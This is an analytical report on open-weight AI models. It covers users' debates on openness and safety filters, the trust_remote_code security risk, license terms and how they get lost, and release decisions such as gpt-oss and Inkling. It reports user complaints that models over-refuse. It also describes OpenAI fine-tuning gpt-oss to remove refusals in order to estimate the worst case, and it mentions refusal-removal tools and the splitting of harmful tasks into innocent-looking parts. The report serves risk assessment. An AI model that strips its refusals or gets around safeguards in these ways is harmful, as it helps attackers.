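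Some developers do answer, such as Geneformer's maintainer, who replied to every request for missing code or data that Choksi and colleagues describe. A researcher who represents a scientific consortium has good reason to reply, since other scientists need those materials to check its results. On the page for OpenAI's Whisper, a user asked about offline and commercial use, and another user answered with a link to the license. One Hugging Face employee wrote 29% of all the comments there, so an answer that looks official may come from the website's staff rather than the model's developer.

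### What OrangeMix's creator disclosed

An individual called WarriorMama777 made the anime image model OrangeMix by merging other models. In the model card, WarriorMama777 warns that the model can produce sexual images and says users are responsible for them. WarriorMama777 also writes that many of the merged models use data from sites that "could be interpreted as illegal", that one source model came from a leak, and that "this should be watched carefully".

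Few developers describe the problems with their own model so frankly. In the disclaimer, WarriorMama777 explains the risks but not the decision to accept them. WarriorMama777 published the model anyway, so the legal doubts presumably didn't outweigh the benefits of sharing it. Those benefits might have been better images, popularity or the pleasure of making something, but the disclaimer doesn't show which.

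The disclaimer puts responsibility on users but doesn't make the model safer or answer their practical questions. One user asked whether a version of OrangeMix could be used commercially, because the model's page seemed to allow it while other sites did not. People can license only the rights they hold, so a creator who built on leaked weights may be unable to give a reliable answer.

Even so, Choksi and colleagues describe an active and productive group of users around OrangeMix. They suggest this is because the permitted uses match what people want from the model, whereas Llama 3's restrictions frustrate its users. The difference could also arise because people have to apply for access to Llama 3, while anyone can download OrangeMix. People who want anime pictures also probably worry less about legal terms than companies building products on Llama.

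### Purists and pragmatists on r/LocalLLaMA

Some of the longest arguments take place on Reddit, where people can compare models from many developers. Lee and colleagues collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from r/LocalLLaMA, a forum for people who run models on their own computers, covering March 10, 2023, to January 30, 2025. From the topics they selected, they took 55 heavily discussed posts about openness and adoption and 79 about how members develop models and tools.

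Those add up to 134 posts. The paper's methods section first gives the same total, with 2,270 comments, but later describes a final sample of 124 posts with 14,813 comments. The discrepancy matters little for the paper's conclusions, which concern the range of opinions rather than how common each one is, but it would make any percentages unreliable. Choosing posts with many comments also favors subjects that people argue about.

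Lee and colleagues found that members disagree about what "open source" should mean for AI. Those they call purists want to protect the term. Some insist on the weights, training code and data, so that others can rebuild the model. Other purists apply the rules for ordinary software, which don't require a program's icons or other resources to be open as long as users can substitute their own. They treat weights as one of these resources and conclude that open code for running a model is enough. The two groups can therefore disagree about whether the same release is open source, although both claim to be defending the established meaning.

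Pragmatists care about what they can do with a model. Very few of them could afford to retrain a large model, so they value the finished weights far more than the materials used to make them. One member called the source of a language model "economically useless". Another asked critics to be more grateful to Meta, because so many projects depended on its free models. Pragmatists also noted that most people will never come close to the commercial limits in the licenses.

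They have a good point about retraining, but auditors can search training data for private information or benchmark answers without training a model. People who never search the data themselves can still benefit when others do.

Members were fairly relaxed about companies' motives. They recognized that Meta could gain from giving away models if this made its other products more valuable, and that it had benefited from the many projects built on Llama. Some members sold fine-tuned models or installation services themselves. In their view, a release can be both self-interested and generous, so a commercial motive doesn't show whether the release was good for users.

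Some requests in the forum led to projects becoming more open or more capable. The developers of a voice assistant and of PocketPal, an app for running language models on a phone, published their code after other members showed strong interest. When the creator of the model WizardVicunaLM could not afford to train larger versions, volunteers donated computing power and trained them. These projects belonged to individuals who took part in the discussions and apparently had little to lose, so they are weaker evidence of how a large company would respond.

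### How r/LocalLLaMA discusses safety

Many members in the study by Lee and colleagues objected to safety filters, mostly in closed models, which they called paternalistic. One compared a restricted model to "a dull knife that can't cut". They wanted to set their own standards, and some used uncensored models for horror stories or erotic role-play. Members defended the role-play as a safer alternative to conventional pornography.

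These objections help explain why people choose open-weight models, but they don't necessarily describe how open-weight developers trained theirs. A discussion of Google's open-weight Gemma models is more direct evidence. When asked what they wanted from a future version, users suggested looser content filters, along with support for more languages and custom personalities. By requesting looser filters, they were asking Google to give up some protection to make the models more useful, or at least to stop blocking things they considered harmless.

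Members saw little added danger in letting people fine-tune models freely, arguing that bad actors will exist whether or not models are available. That is true, but it leaves out how much a model helps them. A model could let a careless scammer write convincing messages in ten languages, or it could add nothing to what the scammer could already do. How much a model helps will differ between fraud, hacking and biological weapons.

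Members were also strongly suspicious of regulation, including SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of certain large models to be able to shut them down. They objected that a developer can't shut down copies on other people's computers. Some believed that large companies were using safety as an excuse to control access to data and keep out competitors.

Others thought companies were releasing weights partly to get ahead of the law, since "enforcement becomes pointless" once everyone has a copy. That worries critics of open release, but many users see weights that nobody can recall as protection against governments and companies.

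Members also warned that banning models from trusted websites would push people toward less trustworthy sources. One contrasted files from Hugging Face and GitHub with "a random torrent". This is a serious software security argument, because an altered file could infect the computer of anyone who opens it. It doesn't cover misuse of a genuine copy of a dangerous model, so it supports keeping trustworthy download sites but not releasing every model on them.

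### How users received gpt-oss

The study's data end in January 2025, more than six months before OpenAI released gpt-oss. The reactions below come from the press, Hugging Face and OpenAI's forum, so they can't show whether opinion on r/LocalLLaMA had changed by then.

A VentureBeat reporter estimated that early reviews were split almost evenly between good and bad. The estimate was a personal impression from the first day or so, not a survey.

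OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes safety as "foundational" to the company's open models and warns that attackers could fine-tune them to get around refusals. But some users thought the original models already refused too much.

One of the more detailed complaints is *gpt-oss120b does not actually support 131072 output tokens* (tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes). A user asked the model for a long piece of creative writing that should have fit within its limits, and it refused, citing OpenAI policy. The user argued that limits on length belong in the software around a model, especially when the model runs on the user's own machine. The user predicted that building these limits into the weights would drive people to tools that remove every refusal.

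If the prediction is right, an unnecessary refusal can make a model less safe as well as less useful. Someone who only wanted a longer story might switch to a version that also answers requests for dangerous information. The leader of the deepfake project made a similar argument against a pornography filter. Both arguments depend on how many people would switch, and neither the thread nor the interview gives a number. The complaint also relies on the explanation the model generated for its refusal. Such explanations can be false, so this one isn't good evidence that OpenAI had a policy against long answers.

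In *Gpt5 20b oss censorship and limits*, a user of OpenAI's forum asked OpenAI to let the smaller model write full, connected summaries of scientific papers. The user argued that the model's limits wasted researchers' time and hurt those who couldn't pay for other tools, and that such summaries would respect copyright. This came closer to negotiation than most complaints because it made a definite request and gave reasons that OpenAI could accept or dispute. However, OpenAI would have needed a new release to make any concession.

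Other exchanges were little more than insults. In *This model's censorship is insane*, users argued over whether one model's censorship of material about the Chinese Communist Party was worse than the refusals of gpt-oss, which one user called "utterly paranoid". Another thought that anyone discussing politics there was behaving like a clown. Users called both restrictions censorship, so counting that word would not distinguish avoiding criticism of a government from refusing a joke about a minority group, though the two serve different purposes.

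OpenAI also faced criticism for releasing the models at all. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* that publishing weights is inherently dangerous and that the company had "caved under various pressures". His objection appeared in his newsletter rather than on the model's discussion page, so a developer who read only that page could easily overestimate how many people want fewer safeguards.

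### Security and convenience: the trust_remote_code setting

Some models have unusual designs that standard software can't run without extra code, which developers include with the weights. Users of Hugging Face's Transformers library can let this code run by setting `trust_remote_code=True`. The code can then do anything on the computer that the user's other programs can, including stealing passwords. For each of these models, someone has to decide whether the convenience is worth the risk.

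Siddiq and colleagues found extra code of this kind in 36,697 of the 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories they examined, or 1.74%. To learn what people thought about running it, they searched several websites for `trust_remote_code` and for `trust_repo`, a similar setting on another platform:

| Source | Search results | Relevant items |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub issues | More than 13,000 | 222 |
| GitHub pull requests | More than 4,000 | 297 |
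| Hugging Face forum posts | 418 | 39 |
| GitHub discussions | 354 | 27 |
| Stack Overflow posts | 289 | 27 |
| PyTorch Hub forum posts | 23 | 0 |

For issues and pull requests, the researchers first removed every item without a setting's name in the title. Two of them then judged whether each remaining item discussed the setting or merely included it in code. They reached only moderate agreement (kappa = 0.50), and a senior colleague settled the differences.

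The title rule made the work manageable but probably excluded relevant arguments. An issue titled "Model won't load" might contain a long dispute about security in the comments. The rule also favors people who already know the setting's name, so the 519 issues and pull requests probably underrepresent beginners.

Siddiq and colleagues sorted the 612 relevant items by the concerns people expressed. Many posts reported technical failures. A model might work when loaded directly but fail through a simpler interface that didn't pass the setting along, or on a cloud service that blocked outside code. Some people wrongly thought the setting only gave permission to read a model's description, which is dangerous because they could run a stranger's code without realizing it.

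Others understood the risk and refused to accept it, because they worried about malicious code or had to follow an employer's security policy. Some competitions and public rankings also banned the setting. To use a model anyway, people downloaded the files and edited them by hand. This let them inspect the code, but they then had to maintain their own version.

People often asked the maintainers of the official library to add a model's code to it. Users would then no longer need the setting, and the code would go through the library's normal review. This would improve both security and convenience, but it would take up the maintainers' time, and there are far more unusual models than anyone could add. So the conflict is partly about who does the work, as well as about security and convenience.

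The researchers also scanned the extra code, and their results suggest that dangerous files are less common than the fears might imply. On Hugging Face, 6.98% of the repositories with such code matched at least one rule from a malware scanner. But 82.54% of the matches came from a rule for recognizing a 3D file format, and the next most common rules detect signs of virtual machines. Matching these rules doesn't prove that a file is harmful. However, a scanner can miss new malware, and loading a single bad model can be enough for a user to lose data.

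Siddiq and colleagues grouped the posts by concern, so their categories don't show how many of the 297 proposed changes the maintainers accepted. Some things clearly did change, since users complained that the setting's default behavior differed between versions of the software, which could break programs that had worked before.

As of October 2025, Hugging Face was scanning uploads for known malware and warning users about the setting, and OpenMMLab's maintainers reviewed every contribution. None of the five platforms in the study fully isolated a model's extra code from the rest of the user's computer. Full isolation would have limited the damage without requiring people to judge the code themselves.

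## What do licenses and license changes show?

Developers commit themselves to terms when they publish a license, whereas they can leave a question on a discussion page unanswered. Dated copies of a license show what the developer allowed at a given time. They are weaker evidence of motives, because one license can contain both rules against harmful use and rules that protect the developer's business.

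### Three kinds of license, clause by clause

Most of the popular open-weight models have ordinary open source software licenses. Among the 500 most-downloaded models, Chae and colleagues counted 223 under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT. Both licenses let anyone use, change, sell and share a model for any purpose if they keep the license text and copyright notices with it. The main difference is that Apache 2.0 also grants rights to use the contributors' patents, which MIT doesn't mention.

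A responsible AI license (RAIL) adds a list of forbidden uses. The OpenRAIL versions let people sell and share the model, but anyone who shares it must pass on the restrictions. One OpenRAIL license, CreativeML Open RAIL-M, covers the image generator Stable Diffusion. Some companies write their own terms instead, such as Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024).

| Subject | Apache 2.0 and MIT | CreativeML Open RAIL-M | Llama 3.2 | Main purpose |
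|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful uses | No limits | A list of forbidden uses in the license | A separate use policy, which the license makes part of the agreement | Safety |
| Very large companies | Same terms as everyone | Same terms as everyone | Must ask Meta for a license if they have more than 700 million monthly users | Commercial |
| Sharing the model | Keep the license text and notices | Also pass on the use restrictions | Include the agreement, display "Built with Llama" and start the names of derivative models with "Llama" | Mixed |
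| Breaking the terms | Only missing text or notices would count | The developer may restrict use | Meta may end the agreement, and the user must then delete the model | Enforcement |

When Meta released Llama 2, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was promoting the model as a way to drive innovation, but Fortune (2023) pointed out the license's 700-million-user limit. Like the revenue limit in Mistral AI's license, this limit does little to prevent misuse. It applies only to companies that had that many users in the month before the model's release, so a startup that passes 700 million a year later is unaffected. The limit therefore covers a few companies that were already very large, probably Meta's biggest rivals.

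Other terms are harder to classify. The naming rule advertises Llama, but it also helps people see which model a derivative came from. A use policy can also contain terms unrelated to harmful use, so counting every clause in one as a safety term would be misleading. For example, the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds rights to Meta's multimodal models from people who live in the European Union and companies based there, although they may use products that contain those models.

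### Why open source licenses can't forbid harmful uses

The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source software bars licenses that exclude a "field of endeavor", such as business or genetic research. One practical reason is that programmers combine components from many authors, and they can do this easily because every open source license permits every use. Suppose someone builds an application from three models. The first model's license bans military use, the second bans medical advice, and the third bans anything "inappropriate". The builder has to obey all three and guess what the third author meant. The third ban resembles one in DeepSeek's own license, which, according to Chae and colleagues, restricted inappropriate content.

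The other reason for the rule is that people disagree about which uses are harmful. The rule stops one author's moral views from shutting others out of shared software. Its supporters can still want laws against some kinds of surveillance or weapons work.

Chae and colleagues reply that models often need bans on high-risk uses, even if ordinary software doesn't. They propose a version of Apache 2.0 rewritten for models, with a use policy attached. Like BLOOM's license, this one wouldn't count as open source. A developer must give up the open source label to ban a harmful use in the license, which is one of the most direct conflicts between safety and openness in the public record.

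### Does a use policy beside Apache 2.0 bind anyone?

Some developers release a model under Apache 2.0 and publish a separate list of forbidden uses. Chae and colleagues argue that the license often overrides the list. Section 2 of Apache 2.0 grants the right to use and share the work without any condition about purpose, and the conditions for sharing in Section 4 don't include obeying a use policy. They also cite Section 9 as showing that users needn't accept the license, but that rule is in Section 9 of the GPL, version 3. Section 9 of Apache 2.0 deals with warranties. Their argument doesn't depend on this citation, because a person who breaks the policy still has the permission that the license gave.

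The developer could claim that the policy is a separate contract, but a contract needs agreement from both sides. American courts have often refused to enforce terms that a website merely links to. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), a federal appeals court held that a customer hadn't agreed to a bookseller's terms just by using a site that linked to them. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues point out in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) that courts have been more willing to enforce conditions written into an open source license itself.

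Copyright may not protect model weights, which would weaken company licenses. Chae and colleagues say there is no settled precedent, but they think courts are less likely to protect weights than code, since copyright requires a human author. If courts don't protect weights, nobody would need the developer's permission to copy them, and even Meta's license would bind only people who had agreed to it as a contract.

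Alibaba has the weakest claim that users agreed to its usage policy for Qwen, since people who download the models may never see it. Inkling's users have a link to its policy, but they don't have to click to accept it. Meta has the strongest claim, because its license makes the use policy part of the agreement and applicants accept the license before they get access. But someone who gets a copy from another user may never have accepted any terms.

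### Four changes in license terms

Of the four changes described here, two altered commercial terms and two removed restrictions on harmful use.

The Llama 2 license (Meta, 2023) limited competition by barring people from using the model or its output to improve any other large language model. The Hugging Face copy of the Llama 3 license, from April 2024, has the same ban directly after the clause on the use policy. In the *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement*, from July 2024, the ban no longer follows that clause. By Llama 3.2, two months later, people could train other models on Llama's output as long as they put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name.

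The use policy and the 700-million-user limit stayed in all these versions and remain in Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*. So Meta made Llama more open without giving up a safety term. It lost some protection from competitors and gained free advertising. The license files don't include a reason for the change. Meta may have wanted to attract developers, or it may have concluded that it could seldom prove which model's output a rival had trained on.

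Google gave up more when it released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 on April 2, 2026. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* made a Prohibited Use Policy part of the agreement for earlier Gemma models, but Apache 2.0 has no such policy. Google named openness as its value in the announcement, *Gemma 4* (2026), which describes open technology as "good for our company, good for our users" and good for the world, and argues that collaboration and rigorous testing work better than isolated effort.

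The mention of the company is candid, and Google could benefit in several ways. Alibaba was already offering most Qwen models under Apache 2.0, so Gemma's extra terms put it at a disadvantage. The terms also made Gemma awkward to build on. *Ornith-1.0* (Willison, 2026) describes a coding model that the company DeepReinforce built on Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 and released under the MIT license. As far as Willison can tell, the Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 licenses allow this, and Willison contrasts them with the "janky" terms on earlier Gemma models.

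The EU's AI Act may also have influenced Google's decision. According to Chae and colleagues, the Act exempts models under a free and open source license from some documentation duties, unless the model poses a systemic risk. The exemption gives any developer an incentive to drop use restrictions, but nothing in Google's stated reasons shows that it played a part.

How much safety Google gave up by dropping its old policy depends on whether the policy ever stopped anyone. For example, it banned sexual chatbots. If the ban kept companies from building them, dropping it removed a real obstacle, but if companies ignored it, Google gave up only an enforcement right it wasn't using.

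DeepSeek made a similar move when it released V4 Pro under MIT. Its own license for earlier models had banned military use and restricted the use of personal data, among other things. The new license doesn't give a reason for the change, but it may have been commercial. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site about open models that are no longer free for everyone, reports that DeepSeek kept MIT while raising its own peak-hour prices by 350%. By this account, DeepSeek can let anyone host the model because it expects to run it more cheaply than other hosts can.

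Other Chinese developers went the opposite way in 2026. Moonshot AI still lets people download, modify and sell products based on Kimi K3, but a company that sells access to the model as a service must sign a separate agreement if its total revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $20 million in any 12 months. Because the threshold counts total revenue, a cloud company with $10 billion in revenue needs an agreement as soon as it offers K3 to customers. Internal use is exempt.

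Alibaba put similar limits on its flagship Qwen3.8-Max but left the smaller Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0. MiniMax, which is sometimes grouped with these companies, loosened its terms. It had banned all commercial use of M2.7, and it replaced the ban with a $20 million revenue threshold for M3.

Huxiu attributes all of this to money. Hosting open models has become a large business, and the developers want a share of it but have earned little so far. Moonshot has held talks with companies including Microsoft and DigitalOcean about taking up to 30% of revenue, but SiliconFlow, the largest independent Chinese hosting company, had revenue of only about $7.7 million in 2025, well below every threshold. The new limits make the models less open to large hosting companies.

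### What people ask about licenses

Most license discussions are more routine than these changes. Wang and colleagues read 337 license issues from GitHub and 255 license discussions from Hugging Face (171 about models and 84 about datasets). In 54% of the 592 threads, someone wanted a missing license added, and in 30% someone wanted an existing one changed, which gives the study's headline figure of 84%.

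The two categories account for 76% of threads about models, and questions about what a license allows make up another 21%, compared with under 4% on GitHub. People seem less sure what they may do with a model than with a program. This uncertainty is a drawback of custom terms, and it affects people who are trying to obey them.

Only 10 of the 592 threads discussed why a developer had picked one license over another, and only three of those were about models. Developers would be most likely to name a value in threads like these, so license discussions provide very little evidence about their motives.

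Many questions also went unanswered. Half of the model threads were still open when the researchers collected them, compared with 12% of the GitHub issues. Wang and colleagues describe these threads as unresolved even after two years, though some were probably newer than that. Of the 86 closed threads, 51 were closed within a day and 83 within 90 days, so a developer who hasn't dealt with a license question in three months will probably never do so.

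### How restrictions disappear

A license can protect people only if its terms stay with the model as others build on it. Wang and colleagues traced 68,778 supply chains, each linking an application on GitHub to a model and in some cases to the model's training data. They found at least one license conflict in 52% of the chains.

That figure is weak evidence about safety. The researchers counted a conflict whenever the license further down the chain was more permissive on any of 23 terms, including small differences in attribution and patent rules. Among conflicts between applications and models, about 62% involved a missing license and another 23% a mismatch between Apache 2.0 and MIT, which most developers treat as interchangeable. The only AI license in the ten most common pairs was an OpenRAIL license, in a pair that made up 0.89% of conflicts. Among conflicts between models and their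 base models, 4.08% were between Apache 2.0 and the Llama 2 license. But the percentages for this group match a total of only 49 conflicts, in which case the 4.08% would be two models.

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, came closer to measuring the loss of safety terms. They searched GitHub for applications that load popular Hugging Face models and compared each application's license with the model's. In 128,568 of 362,424 cases (35.5%), the two licenses were incompatible, nearly always because the application's license dropped a restriction. Only 0.4% of the links from models with AI-specific licenses led to an application that also had an AI-specific license.

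The result depends heavily on Jewitt and colleagues' assumption that an application must include the terms of an AI license even if its own code has a different license. Cases in which a permissive license replaced an AI license account for 84.9% of the conflicts they found. Without them, the conflict rate would be about 5%. Two older sets of compatibility rules, which weren't written for AI licenses, gave rates of 3.2% and 1.1%.

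The rule is reasonable for an application that includes the weights, but many applications contain only a line of code that downloads the model from Hugging Face. Meta requires anyone who distributes a product or service that "contains" Llama to provide a copy of its license, and a lawyer could argue that a program that only downloads the model doesn't contain it. The 35.5% is therefore better evidence that applications fail to mention restrictions than that their developers broke the law.

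Derivative models are a clearer case, because they do include the original weights or changes to them. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) compared 320,065 pairs of models on Hugging Face in which one derived from the other. The licenses differed in about 48,000 pairs, or 15%. The changes were mostly from company licenses such as Gemma's and Llama's to licenses such as Apache 2.0. Models under the Gemma license most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT models, although Google required anyone passing on Gemma or a derivative to include Gemma's terms.

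Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action. That may be true, but careless labeling would produce much the same shift away from company licenses, even if developers had no view about openness. The Gemma license applies only to Google's models, so hardly anyone would put it on a derivative of something else. Someone who mislabels a Gemma derivative will usually pick a common license such as Apache 2.0.

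The permissive-washing audit supports the idea that carelessness explains a lot. Jewitt and colleagues looked only at chains in which the dataset, model and application were all labeled as permissively licensed. These licenses require little, mainly that people keep the license text and copyright notice. Of 4,077 models, 95.8% lacked the full license text and only 3.2% had both the text and a notice, compared with 74.2% of applications that had both. Large organizations did no better. Of 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent ones, only 7 had both.

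Of the 2,104 applications that used a model with both the license text and a notice, only 121 (5.75%) kept the notice. Hugging Face asks uploaders to name a license in the model card's metadata, and many evidently do only that.

None of these missing notices concerned safety, but they help in interpreting the studies that did look at restrictions. Few developers object to crediting someone else's work, yet most omit the credit. So when the same people omit a ban on discrimination or deception, that isn't good evidence that they oppose the ban.

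### From an OpenRAIL model to an MIT application

One of the chains that Wang and colleagues reported to developers shows what gets lost. A GitHub project called erasing had an MIT license but used a model under CreativeML Open RAIL-M. According to Chae and colleagues' comparison of use policies, that license restricts uses in nine areas, none of which MIT mentions:

- causing harm or infringing other people's rights
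- breaking the law
- deceiving people or spreading misinformation
- misusing personal data
- making automated decisions about people
- exploiting people
- discriminating against people
- medical uses, such as giving medical advice
- legal uses, such as law enforcement

The project's MIT license also left out the requirement to pass these limits on. Someone who read only that license would think they could use everything in the project for any purpose.

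The limits still applied legally, because the project's developers couldn't give away rights they didn't hold. A user who followed the link to the model's own page would still have found the limits. But users further down the chain no longer received notice of them, so a hospital or police department might not know there were restrictions to respect.

After Wang and colleagues reported the conflict, the developers fixed it. The researchers reported 60 such problems in total, of which developers confirmed 11, denied 9 and hadn't answered about the other 40. By the time of the paper, developers had corrected 8 of the confirmed cases. One that remained was HELMET, an MIT project that used a Llama 2 model. The terms missing there included not only Meta's use policy but also its 700-million-user limit and its ban on using Llama 2 to improve rival models, so not all of them were meant to protect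 the public.

### Are use restrictions theater?

Critics can make a strong case that use restrictions are for show. A developer usually can't see what people do with downloaded weights. If it finds a violation, the user may be anonymous or live in another country, and a lawsuit may cost more than a small developer can afford. Even if the developer sues, a court might not enforce the terms. Many of the forbidden uses, such as fraud, are already crimes, and a person willing to risk prison won't be deterred by a license. On this view, the restrictions make the developer look responsible and create legal uncertainty for honest users without stopping criminals.

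In *Stronger Together* (2023), Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues at Hugging Face defend responsible AI licenses as one part of a larger system. A project first writes an ethical charter that sets out its values. The license then turns some of those values into legal obligations, and the model card gives people the technical facts needed to meet those obligations. Chae and colleagues add that a written policy can set shared standards even where nobody sues, and that it gives websites grounds to remove a model.

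Critics and supporters of license restrictions are partly talking about different users. Critics usually have criminals in mind, and restrictions are weakest against them. Restrictions are more likely to work on an employer that wants to screen applicants automatically or a clinic that wants a chatbot to give medical advice. These uses may be legal, and the organizations can be identified, have lawyers and have something to lose. Wang and colleagues obtained corrections in 8 out of 60 cases, which suggests that some people respond when they learn of a conflict. But 8 isn't many, and correcting a license file is much easier than giving up a profitable use.

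Developers have more incentive to enforce commercial terms than safety terms. Microsoft and DigitalOcean had reason to talk to Moonshot because Moonshot stands to gain a share of their revenue and will presumably press for it. A developer earns nothing by catching a clinic that ignores a ban on medical advice. Safety terms might work better if someone had the money and the motive to enforce them, but the licenses described here leave enforcement to the developer.

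No one has tested whether license restrictions reduce harm. Chae and colleagues call for studies that compare misuse of models with stronger and weaker terms, but acknowledge that it would be hard to prove the terms caused any difference. Developers who add restrictions are also likely to train their models to refuse more requests. A better test would follow one model whose terms changed while its safeguards stayed the same. Gemma 4 doesn't qualify because Google released a new model and a new license on the same day.

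## How do developers justify releasing, delaying or withdrawing weights?

A license matters only once a developer has decided to publish a model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on advanced open-weight models, finds no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release them, so each developer sets its own. Five cases from 2019 to 2026 show what developers examined and what reasons they gave:

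| Case | Options | Risk examined | Evidence | Stated reason | Who decided | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Publish, withhold or publish in stages | Fake news, spam, impersonation | Outside research and a watch for misuse | Time to study smaller versions first | OpenAI | Full weights after nine months |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2022–2024 | Keep or delete the official page | Sexual images of children | Discoveries after release | Unclear | Runway | Copies still circulate |
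| gpt-oss, 2025 | Publish on schedule or test further | Biological and chemical threats, hacking | Tests of maliciously fine-tuned versions | Below OpenAI's danger threshold, little added risk | OpenAI, after an internal safety group reviewed the tests | Release about three weeks late |
| Inkling, July 2026 | Publish weights or only preview the model | Weapons, hacking, other misuse, loss of control | Internal and outside tests, a fine-tuning study | No material risk beyond existing open models | Thinking Machines Lab | Full explanation 16 days after release |
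| DeepSeek's policy, December 2026 | Offer a hosted service only, or weights too | Hacking, chemical and biological threats, manipulation, loss of control | Tests without guardrails, comparison with rivals | Managing risk while keeping the value of openness | An internal ethics committee, for stronger models | Too early to tell |

### An early staged release and a late withdrawal

In February 2019, OpenAI published a small version of GPT-2, a text generator, and held back the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters. It released two medium-sized versions in May and August and the full version in November. Between releases, the company worked with outside researchers and looked for signs of misuse.

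One of the outside studies, from Cornell University, asked people how credible they found the generated text. They rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest model's 6.72, so by November withholding the full model was preventing little. OpenAI also said it had found no strong evidence of misuse, but it could only have seen misuse of the smaller versions. Two graduate students at Brown University had already trained and published a model the same size as the full GPT-2, so OpenAI's caution had delayed access to a model of that size by some months but couldn't have delayed it much longer.

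Runway published the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 all at once in October 2022. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* recounts that people discovered only afterward that the model could generate child sexual abuse material. Runway removed it from Hugging Face in August 2024, but copies still circulate. Transformer therefore argues that developers should test every open-weight model before release, even those unlikely to be dangerous, such as DeepSeek's V3.2.

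### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

On July 11, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would postpone its open-weight model to run more safety tests. It released gpt-oss on August 5.

OpenAI examined whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger gpt-oss model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. OpenAI defines a model as having High biological capability if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

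*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested what an attacker could do with its open-weight model. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, who could train the model further but couldn't build one like it from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests, which reduced refusals almost to zero and preserved its general abilities. They then trained one version on biology problems, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking puzzles.

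OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss mainly with o3, a closed model it had rated below High capability. On OpenAI's own biology tests, gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On four outside tests, run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with browsing. The extra training barely improved its hacking. In simulated computer networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any attack without hints. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss hadn't reached High capability in either field.

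The answer to the second question was less clear. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. But on TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss did significantly better than other open models even before the malicious training. Biologists wrote that test from lab procedures they had used themselves and that weren't available online, so a model could hardly have memorized the answers. This makes gpt-oss's lead more worrying than an equal lead on a test built from public material.

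OpenAI gave malicious training only to its own models, so it underestimated what an attacker could get from rival models. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it probably was, which is the safer way to err.

METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the methods before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI considered only those it could carry out within 14 business days. It reports that it adopted nine, but the entries in METR's table add up to eight. The most important gap was in the definition of High capability. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not say what they were or how it had chosen them.

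METR didn't assess whether OpenAI should release the model. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication. METR removed a reference to an early draft at OpenAI's request, but says this didn't change its conclusions. The review is good evidence that OpenAI tried hard to make the model dangerous, but much weaker evidence that the model fell below a sensible limit.

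### Marginal risk

OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab both relied heavily on the argument that similar models were already available. This is an argument about marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what would happen anyway:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

A developer either releases a model or doesn't, so nobody can observe the outcomes of both choices. Developers therefore compare the model's scores on tests of dangerous skills with those of other models, and the result depends on which models they choose. Suppose a new model scores 70 on a hacking test, the best open model 60 and the best closed model 80. Releasing the new model would raise the highest score among models anyone can download by 10 points, but it would seem to add nothing when compared with the closed model.

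The comparison with closed models is fair only if attackers can make full use of those models. They usually can't, because providers can watch for abuse and ban customers. Wallace and colleagues compared the biology abilities of gpt-oss with those of a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests. They describe this version as an upper limit on what an attacker could get from o3 by tricking it or by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. The further real attackers fall short of that limit, the more an open model of equal ability would add to what they can do.

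Marginal risk can also stay small while total risk grows. If ten developers each publish a model that scores 2 points more than the last, each can truthfully say that it added little, yet together they raised the score by 20 points. Wallace and colleagues warn that risk could reach a dangerous level through a series of such releases, and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

For Inkling, the ordinary benchmark results in the model card, *Inkling*, fit the company's claim that it added little. They date from July 14, 2026:

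| Test | Inkling | Best open rival | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 63.8 | 82.7 (GLM 5.2) | 89.5 (GPT 5.6 Sol) |
| SWE-bench Pro (programming) | 54.3% | 62.1% (GLM 5.2) | 80.0% (Claude Fable 5) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only (expert questions) | 29.7% | 40.1% (GLM 5.2) | 53.3% (Claude Fable 5) |

None of these tests measures how much a model helps an attacker, but someone who wanted a capable open model for hacking would have had little reason to prefer Inkling to GLM 5.2 based on these results. Thinking Machines Lab also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customizing it, could make harmful abilities easier to use. This matters because a weaker model can still add risk if more people can get it to work.

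The gap between open and closed models also affects how long defenders have to prepare. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws across every major operating system and browser. The company gave trusted organizations early access so they could fix such flaws. The longer an open model takes to match that ability, the more flaws defenders can fix first.

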